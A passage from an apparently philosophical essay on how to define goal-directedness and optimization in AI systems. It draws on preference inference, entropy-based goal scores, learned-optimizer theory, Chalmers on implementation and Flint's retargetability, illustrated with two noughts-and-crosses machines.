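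The reversed pairs agree about every purchase, so we can predict what the shopper will buy without choosing between them, but we have to choose if we are buying fruit for her. The choice therefore matters for AI systems that infer people's preferences in order to act on them, which are the paper's subject. The paper concludes that such systems need "normative assumptions", meaning assumptions about what people want or how rational they are that nobody can deduce from observation alone. People often agree about what others want, so they must already share some of these assumptions.

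### Does implementation have a sign problem?

Computation has a similar reversal. In the circuit above, swapping the labels 0 and 1 turns "and" into "or", and the two descriptions are equally simple and predict the same voltages. Nobody has to choose between them, because each is true under its own labelling. But "she wants apples" and "she wants to avoid apples but always fails" can't both be true in the sense that matters to someone buying her fruit. So determining the direction is an extra difficulty for claims about goals that mostly doesn't arise for claims about computation.

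The split between planner and reward has a closer counterpart in the split between processor and program. We can describe a computer's behaviour as the joint result of these two. In principle, we could pair the same behaviour with any program by imagining a processor that produces that behaviour whatever program it is given. This processor corresponds exactly to the planner that ignores the reward.

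In a real computer, we can settle the matter by running a different program on the same processor and watching what happens. Chalmers' requirement that different parts of an automaton correspond to separate physical regions allows such tests. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem doesn't, because a policy shows only what the planner does with the reward function the person actually has. To learn more about the planner, we would have to change what the shopper wants without changing how she chooses, and we may not know how to do that to a person. The theorem therefore shows that behaviour alone can tell us little about what she wants, but it doesn't show that there is no fact about what she wants.

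### Scoring a mouse

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn Dennett's idea into a number. On their definition, a decision is goal-directed towards a utility function to the extent that we can predict it well by supposing that it optimizes that function. Their example is a mouse in the middle of a corridor, with cheese at the left or right end, each equally likely. The calculation has four steps:

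1. Choose a decision, such as which way the mouse goes, and a target, such as whether it gets the cheese.
2. Choose a utility function U that depends on the target.
3. For every average utility the mouse could achieve, find the most random policy that achieves it. This gives a set of predictions for mice at every level of competence.
4. Take the prediction from this set that best matches the mouse's actual policy π, and measure how much better it does than a prediction that treats all options as equally likely.

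For a single decision D with k options, in a situation s that the mouse observes, the score is

$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\log \pi'(D \mid s) - \log \tfrac{1}{k}\right]$$

where π′ ranges over the policies from step 3. The name is short for "maximum entropy goal-directedness", since entropy measures how random a policy is. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, it scores 0.19 with natural logarithms, or about 0.28 bits. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 1 bit, and one that goes either way at random scores 0.

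A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 1 bit for wanting cheese, because the set in step 3 includes mice that are as bad as possible at getting it. MacDermott and colleagues point out that one could make the score negative whenever the mouse does worse than chance, but they keep the unsigned version for simplicity. The score measures whether the mouse's results are likely to be accidental, and never getting the cheese is no more likely to happen by accident than always getting it.

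The baseline here is a random choice among the system's options, whereas Yudkowsky's is a distribution over outcomes. This handles the bottle cap case, because a cap has only one option, so k is 1 and the score is 0 however much water it keeps in. But someone still has to list the options. If we also count staying still as an option for the mouse, the perfect mouse's score rises from 1 bit to about 1.58, although its behavior hasn't changed.

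If we don't know the system's goal, we choose a class of utility functions and take the highest score among them. That score depends heavily on the class we choose. Suppose the shopper chooses once from each pair of three fruits, and utility can depend only on which fruits she gets. If her choices fit an ordering, she scores 3 bits. If they form a loop, she scores 0, because no set of utilities for the three fruits predicts the loop better than chance. But if utility can also depend on what else was on offer, she scores 3 bits either way.

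MacDermott and colleagues note that any policy without randomness gets the maximum score if the utility function can depend on the system's own actions and the class of utility functions is rich enough. They avoid this problem by leaving the actions out of the target, and mention a penalty for complicated utility functions as an alternative. The penalty seems worth adding even when the target leaves out the actions. A consistent shopper with ten fruits scores 45 bits, and the measure does not subtract the roughly 22 bits needed to state her ordering.

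In one of their experiments, an agent crosses a small grid towards a goal square while avoiding a cliff. When they enlarged the goal from one square to a region, the score for that goal fell, because more policies would have reached it. The score for an unknown goal, which is calculated by searching for the best-fitting goal, stayed high. This was because the agent always headed for the nearest part of the region, so a narrower goal consisting of just those squares predicted its route better than the goal they had given it.

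### Ability, effort and mistakes

Work since 2024 has focused on what behavioural scores leave out. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* describes several awkward cases for the mouse, including one with no cheese and one where a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. The worry is that random wandering then looks the same as optimal behaviour. But if every move leads to equal utility, the measure gives every policy a score of 0, which seems right.

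A more serious objection in the same paper concerns how finely to describe the goal. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or to stop being hungry. We can distinguish some of these goals by replacing the cheese with something else, as we distinguished Maurice's preferences by giving him another choice. We can't distinguish them all, because any finite set of trials fits more than one description. The objection shows that the evidence never fixes a goal completely, which is also true of most scientific hypotheses, but not that all goals fit it equally well.

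Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate goal-directedness from ability. They ask how much of its ability a system uses on a task that somebody has given it:

$$\text{GD} = \frac{\text{actual result} - \text{random result}}{\text{best result its abilities allow} - \text{random result}}$$

All three results are averages. Suppose we send a shopper to buy ripe pears from a shop where half the pears are ripe. When we test only her ability to judge pears, nine in ten of her picks are ripe, but on the shopping trip only seven in ten are. Her score is (0.7 − 0.5)/(0.9 − 0.5), or 0.5. If only three in ten of her picks on the trip were ripe, she would score −0.5, so her score can be negative, unlike the mouse's.

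A study in spring 2025 tested eight language models, all since superseded, on tasks with toy blocks. Most of the models didn't fully use their abilities. For instance, they often measured a block's height too few times when measuring was only one step in a larger task.

This approach supplies some of what Armstrong and Mindermann found missing, because it estimates the system's competence separately. But Everitt and colleagues infer competence from the system's performance on smaller tasks, which assumes that it tries on those tasks. If the shopper also judged pears carelessly in the test, we would mistake her for someone who was doing her best but had a poor sense of ripeness. The assumption is reasonable, but it is normative in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense. The method also can't discover a goal, because it needs one to start from.

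Arghal, Chen and colleagues observe in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) that there is still no established method for attributing goals reliably. They had a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, move through small grids towards a goal square. In some grids it needed a key to open a door on the way, and it always fetched the key and reached the goal. In others they removed the door but left the now useless key. The model still picked up the key on 17 per cent of runs, and three-quarters of its mistaken moves were towards it.

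Those moves are ambiguous in the same way as the eye-level orange. The model may put some value on keys, or it may value only the goal square and get distracted by keys. The moves alone can't distinguish between these explanations, and both are easy to state.

Arghal and colleagues therefore also looked inside the model. They trained probes, which are small classifiers that read information from a network's internal activity, and used them to recover rough maps of where the model and the goal were. The model's moves were broadly consistent with these maps. If a move is wrong on the real grid but right on the internal map, we can attribute it to a mistake about the grid without supposing a different goal. But the maps don't show whether the model is seeking the goal square or avoiding it, since an agent avoiding the square would also need to know where it was.

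## Two noughts-and-crosses players: optimization defined by internal search

When a system's behaviour fits more than one goal, we can look inside it, as Arghal and colleagues did with their probes. Some people would go further and define optimization by what happens inside a system. Their case is easiest to see with two machines that arrive at exactly the same moves in different ways.

Two machines play noughts and crosses. Both always play crosses and move first, and neither ever loses. One searches through the possible continuations before each move. The other looks up its move in a table with a row for each of the 2,423 positions in which it could be crosses' turn. Somebody made the table by running the searching machine on all of these positions and writing down its answers.

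Suppose crosses holds the top left, top middle and bottom left squares, and noughts holds the top right, middle left and centre. It is crosses' turn and three squares are empty. The searching machine scores a win as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, and assumes noughts will choose the reply that is worst for crosses.

| Crosses plays | What noughts can do | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Middle right | Both replies lead to a draw | 0 |
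| Bottom middle | Win by playing middle right, or allow a draw | −1 |
| Bottom right | Win by playing middle right, or allow a draw | −1 |

The searching machine examines 13 possible later positions and plays middle right, which has the highest score. The table machine finds the row for the current position, reads "middle right" and plays it.

The two machines get the same score on any measure based on outcomes. If we rank a win above a draw and a draw above a loss, and our baseline is a random move in this position against a perfect opponent, each machine scores about 1.58 bits, because only one move in three leads to a draw. If we reverse the ranking, each scores 0. The counterfactual condition doesn't distinguish them either, because they would also make the same moves in every position that never comes up.

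### Defining optimization by computation

The commenter who described the rock in a box proposed defining optimization by the computation a system does rather than by outcomes. The commenter first suggested that an agent is an optimizer if it uses abstraction to plan towards some goal. This definition leaves out evolution, so the commenter expected to have to broaden it.

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, define an optimizer more fully as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". They say that whether a system is an optimizer depends on the algorithm it physically implements, not on its input-output behaviour.

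"Risks from Learned Optimization" answers the triviality argument directly. Arguably every system, even a brick, has a "behavioural objective", the objective its behaviour appears to optimize. For a brick, this may just be a function that gives 1 to whatever the brick does and 0 to everything else, and according to the paper, it is neither interesting nor useful to know that a brick maximizes that function. A bottle cap isn't an optimizer because it runs no search, although its designer did. The cap example appeared in a post by Filan, though much of the credit for it belongs to Abram Demski. Filan later said that, in his view, agency is "a mechanical fact about the workings of a system".

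The table machine is like the bottle cap in that the optimization happened earlier, in this case when somebody compiled the table. Hubinger and colleagues hold that a model that learns the right output for each input separately can never be an optimizer in their sense.

They also describe when it pays to search at the time of the move instead of beforehand. Suppose a training process can spend P bits of optimization on a machine that will face N situations, each needing a different response. Giving the machine the ability to do x bits of searching for itself costs f(x) bits. The process spreads what is left over the N situations, so each one gets

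$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

Say P is 1,000 bits and each bit of searching ability uses up 10 bits of it. With five situations, a machine that never searches gets 200 bits per situation, while one that searches as much as it can gets 100. With 2,423 situations, the machine that searches still gets 100, but the other gets about 0.4. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model and point out that noughts and crosses doesn't need search, since simple rules are enough for perfect play. *Institutional AI* (2026) also argues that pressure to compress favours optimization algorithms over lookup tables.

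The search definition gives plausible answers in some cases where the convergence definition did not. The program that solved for √2 symbolically never converged on its answer, but it compared three candidates and kept one with the lowest value, so it arguably searched. But the ball in the valley and a tree no longer count as optimizers. Hubinger and colleagues say that plants merely carry out heuristics that evolution selected, whereas Flint treats a growing tree as a clear case of an optimizing system.

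### The mapping problem returns

If an optimizer is a system that implements a search, we can't tell which systems are optimizers without knowing what it takes to implement a search. The triviality argument about computation therefore also applies to optimization.

On the simple mapping account, defining optimization by internal search makes the original problem worse. A search of one fixed position needs no inputs, so Putnam's method can label a rock's states to match it. With other labels, the same rock counts as searching for a way to lose. In the bare optimization argument, each system had a goal copied from its own history, but here every ordinary system has every goal that a finite program could search for. Requiring an explicit objective function doesn't help, because choosing which physical states represent that function is part of the mapping.

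Chalmers' strong conditionals rule out the rock, and a clock with a dial can't implement a machine that responds to inputs. But Chalmers found that a small addition gets round this. He says a system has an input memory if part of it goes into a different state for every possible sequence of inputs, as a list of the inputs so far would. He then shows that any system with an input memory and a dial implements every finite automaton that has the same input-output behaviour as the system:

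1. Set the dial to 1 and empty the memory. Map this state to a starting state of the automaton.
2. For each possible sequence of inputs, take the physical state that records it and map that to the state the automaton would reach after the same inputs.
3. If any of the automaton's states have not come up, set the dial to 2, start from one of those, and repeat until none are left.

The clock couldn't implement the turnstile because one physical state would have needed two labels. That can't happen here, since every history leaves its own record. The strong conditionals all hold, including those for inputs that nobody ever gives.

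His example is a machine that outputs zero whatever its input. A second machine takes a number and exhaustively checks whether it is prime, but outputs zero at every step, whatever the result. The two have the same input-output behaviour, so the first machine implements the second once we give it a dial and a memory. If we enter 7 and then nothing for three steps, the memory holds "7, blank, blank, blank". We map that state to whatever the prime tester would be doing by then, such as checking whether 7 is divisible by 4, even though the zero machine does no division.

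Chalmers calls this result quite counterintuitive, but says it seems unavoidable for automata of this kind. He adds that if having a mind depended on implementing such an automaton, any two people who behaved alike would be mentally alike, provided each carried a video camera and a dial in their pocket.

We can do the same to the table machine if we add a column to its table that lists how long to wait before each move. The outputs have to match at every step, and without the delays the table machine would answer while the searching machine was still working. If the searching machine examines one position per tick, it takes 13 ticks to answer in the position above.

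While it waits, the table machine has to keep track of the board position and the number of ticks elapsed. If the searching machine starts afresh each turn and ignores anything that happens during its search, these two facts determine its state, so we can map "this position, tick 5" to the searching machine's state at tick 5. The delay takes the place of the input memory, and a dial covers any search states that no position leads to. The table machine therefore counts as searching on this account of implementation.

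The table machine is also searching for a loss. Suppose a program scores a loss as 1 and a win as −1, then picks the move with the lowest score, assuming that noughts will pick the reply with the highest. It makes the same moves as the original program, so we can map the table machine's states to it too. The definition was supposed to depend on more than behaviour, but under it the machine performs every search that could have produced its behaviour, and we could have listed those searches without examining the machine's internals.

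Chalmers notes that an actual lookup table may cause the same trouble without any additions if it is a giant tree with an output for each series of inputs, because the position reached in the tree records the inputs. He is unsure whether a finite tree qualifies, since some of the conditionals fail at its outer edge, but he asks whether a human with a finite lifetime is any better off. This limit hardly matters for a single game of noughts and crosses, which ends within nine moves.

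### Parts that vary separately

The natural repair is Chalmers' requirement that the parts of the automaton's state correspond to separate regions of the system, which can vary independently.

The searching machine stores an imaginary board in one place and the best move so far, with its score, in another. Suppose it has just scored middle right as a draw and we erase only that record. It then scores the other two squares as losses and plays one of them. If we instead change the imaginary board while the machine is examining a line of play, it scores that line wrongly but keeps its earlier results.

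The waiting table machine has no separate parts for these records, so the mapping that worked for whole states fails for separate regions. We derived "best so far: middle right" from the position and the tick count together, so we can't erase the best move without disturbing the rest of the supposed search. If we change the tick count, the machine moves earlier or later, and if we change the stored position, it plays the move from another row.

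We could try to save it by having every part record the state of all the parts at each tick. This is the method that Chalmers found would outgrow the universe. For a search with 12 parts, each record becomes 12 times longer per tick, so after 13 ticks it is about 10¹⁴ times its original length. Noughts and crosses is a small enough game that the records would fit in the universe, but the result would clearly no longer be a table with 2,423 rows.

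So a strict enough account of implementation separates the two machines by what happens when we interfere with their parts. But any weakness in that account, including the unsettled questions about which parts count as separate, also affects this distinction.

It is also hard to say which algorithms are searches, a problem that has nothing to do with mappings. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls "optimization" and "search" ambiguous terms, and Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that no general and precise definition of "optimizer" exists. Take a player that follows the rule "win if you can, otherwise block". To see whether it must block, it checks whether noughts could win at each empty square. That looks like a search one move deep, but it is also the kind of simple rule that search was supposed to contrast with.

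Another machine might search each new position once, store the answer, and look it up if the position comes up again. After enough games, it would never search. It would be odd to say that it stopped being an optimizer at one particular game. A post that summarizes Beren's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation* treats fresh search and the reuse of earlier results as two ends of a spectrum, which seems right for this machine.

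A system's search can also have no effect on what it does. The prime tester's calculation never affects its output, and we could likewise build a player that searches the whole tree, finds the best move, and then plays in the last empty square regardless. It would lose the position above. This player fits the wording of the definition, but it can't be said to optimize for wins, because its search has no effect on its moves. Hubinger and colleagues assume that search gives a system enough structure to have a coherent objective, but add in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is either necessary or sufficient.

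### Giving a system a new target

In *The ground of optimization*, Flint suggests a test based on how a system responds to tampering, which doesn't require knowing what the system computes. Flint calls a system retargetable if a microscopic change would give it a different target set but leave it an equally robust optimizing system.

The ball in the valley generally fails this test, because no microscopic change will make it roll to a different place. But changing the sign in a few critical computations could make the robot that Flint adds to the valley carry the ball to the highest point instead, while still getting around barriers and recovering the ball if it is knocked away. Flint places a tree between these two cases, because we would have to edit the DNA in all its cells to change the shape of its leaves.

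The two players differ in the same way. If we change one bit in the searching machine so that it picks the lowest score at its own turns, it will play to lose against an opponent who is trying to win. It leaves middle right open in the position above and plays for a loss just as consistently in every other position. If we change one entry in the other machine's table, that machine may lose from that position but plays as before from all the others. To make it play for a loss throughout, we have to go through the table row by row. The 222 rows with only one empty square allow no choice of move, which leaves up to 2,201 entries to change.

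This is a version of the experiment that would have helped with the shopper, where we wanted to change what she wanted without changing how she chose. The difference between the machines also matters because it lets us predict what will happen when somebody alters them.

But retargetability doesn't distinguish systems that search from systems that don't. A thermostat doesn't search, yet turning its dial a few millimetres gives it a new target. We could also give the table machine a second table of losing moves and a switch between the two. Changing one bit would then retarget it as thoroughly as it retargets the searching machine.

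Searching regains its advantage if we ask for more targets. Noughts and crosses can end in 958 positions. A searching machine could store its goal as 958 bits that mark which of these to aim for, giving more than 10²⁸⁸ possible goals. Many of these goals would lead to the same moves, and an opponent could prevent others, so the machine wouldn't be equally robust for all of them. Even so, nobody could store a separate table for every goal. Retargetability therefore seems better treated as a matter of degree, measured by how many targets we can reach with a change of a given size.

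In an older online discussion, one participant refused to call water running downhill an optimization process because it isn't retargetable, but was more willing to accept iron balls rolling on a table with magnets underneath, since moving the magnets changes where the balls end up. Someone replied that water poured on any surface will still find a low point, and asked what retargetability had to do with the usual meaning of optimization. Reshaping a valley is a large change, though, whereas switching on an electromagnet can take a single bit. If only small changes count, a ball on a magnetic table can be more retargetable than the noughts-and-crosses lookup table.

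### How small is small?

The test depends on what we count as a small change. In an electronic robot, changing a bit moves very little matter. If we built the same program out of wooden rods, that bit might be a lever as long as your arm. The wooden machine would fail a test that required a microscopic change, though it runs the same search. We could measure the change in bits instead, but then we would need to know which states of the rods stand for bits, which again requires mapping physical states to formal ones.

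We might measure the change as a fraction of the whole system's mass. That treats the two robots more alike and requires no mapping, but it makes the tree harder to classify. Flint counts a seed in the ground as one of the tree's starting points. A seed has far fewer cells than a grown tree, and it developed from a single fertilized cell, in which one change to the DNA might have altered every leaf. The tree therefore becomes less retargetable as it grows, on any measure that adds up the changes in each cell.

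The commenter who wanted to define optimization by computation also pointed out that a tiny change, such as flicking an off switch, can turn a powerful optimizer into something that optimizes nothing. The commenter concluded that we must already know which parts of the system are doing the optimizing before we can measure the size of a disturbance in an interesting way. If so, retargetability can't help to define optimization.

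This seems too strong. We could fix a physical measure in advance, such as the number of atoms displaced, try changes below some limit, and see where the system ends up after each, without knowing what any part is for. Most changes to the robot would do nothing or break it, but if a few reliably sent the ball to the top of the hill, the robot would pass. In practice we would read the program to find the right bit, because trying every change would take too long. The computational description would help us find the change, but the change would have the same effect if nobody had ever described the robot as computing anything.

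The choice of measure remains, and so does Flint's choice of which variables to describe, because a new target has to be defined in terms of some variables. We also have to choose where the system ends. In a comment under his essay, Flint imagined a robot that moves a vase to whatever latitude and longitude we enter in its memory. He pointed out that entering new coordinates in effect puts a different object into the room each time. If we count the coordinates as an input instead, we have one robot that follows instructions, and nobody has retargeted it.
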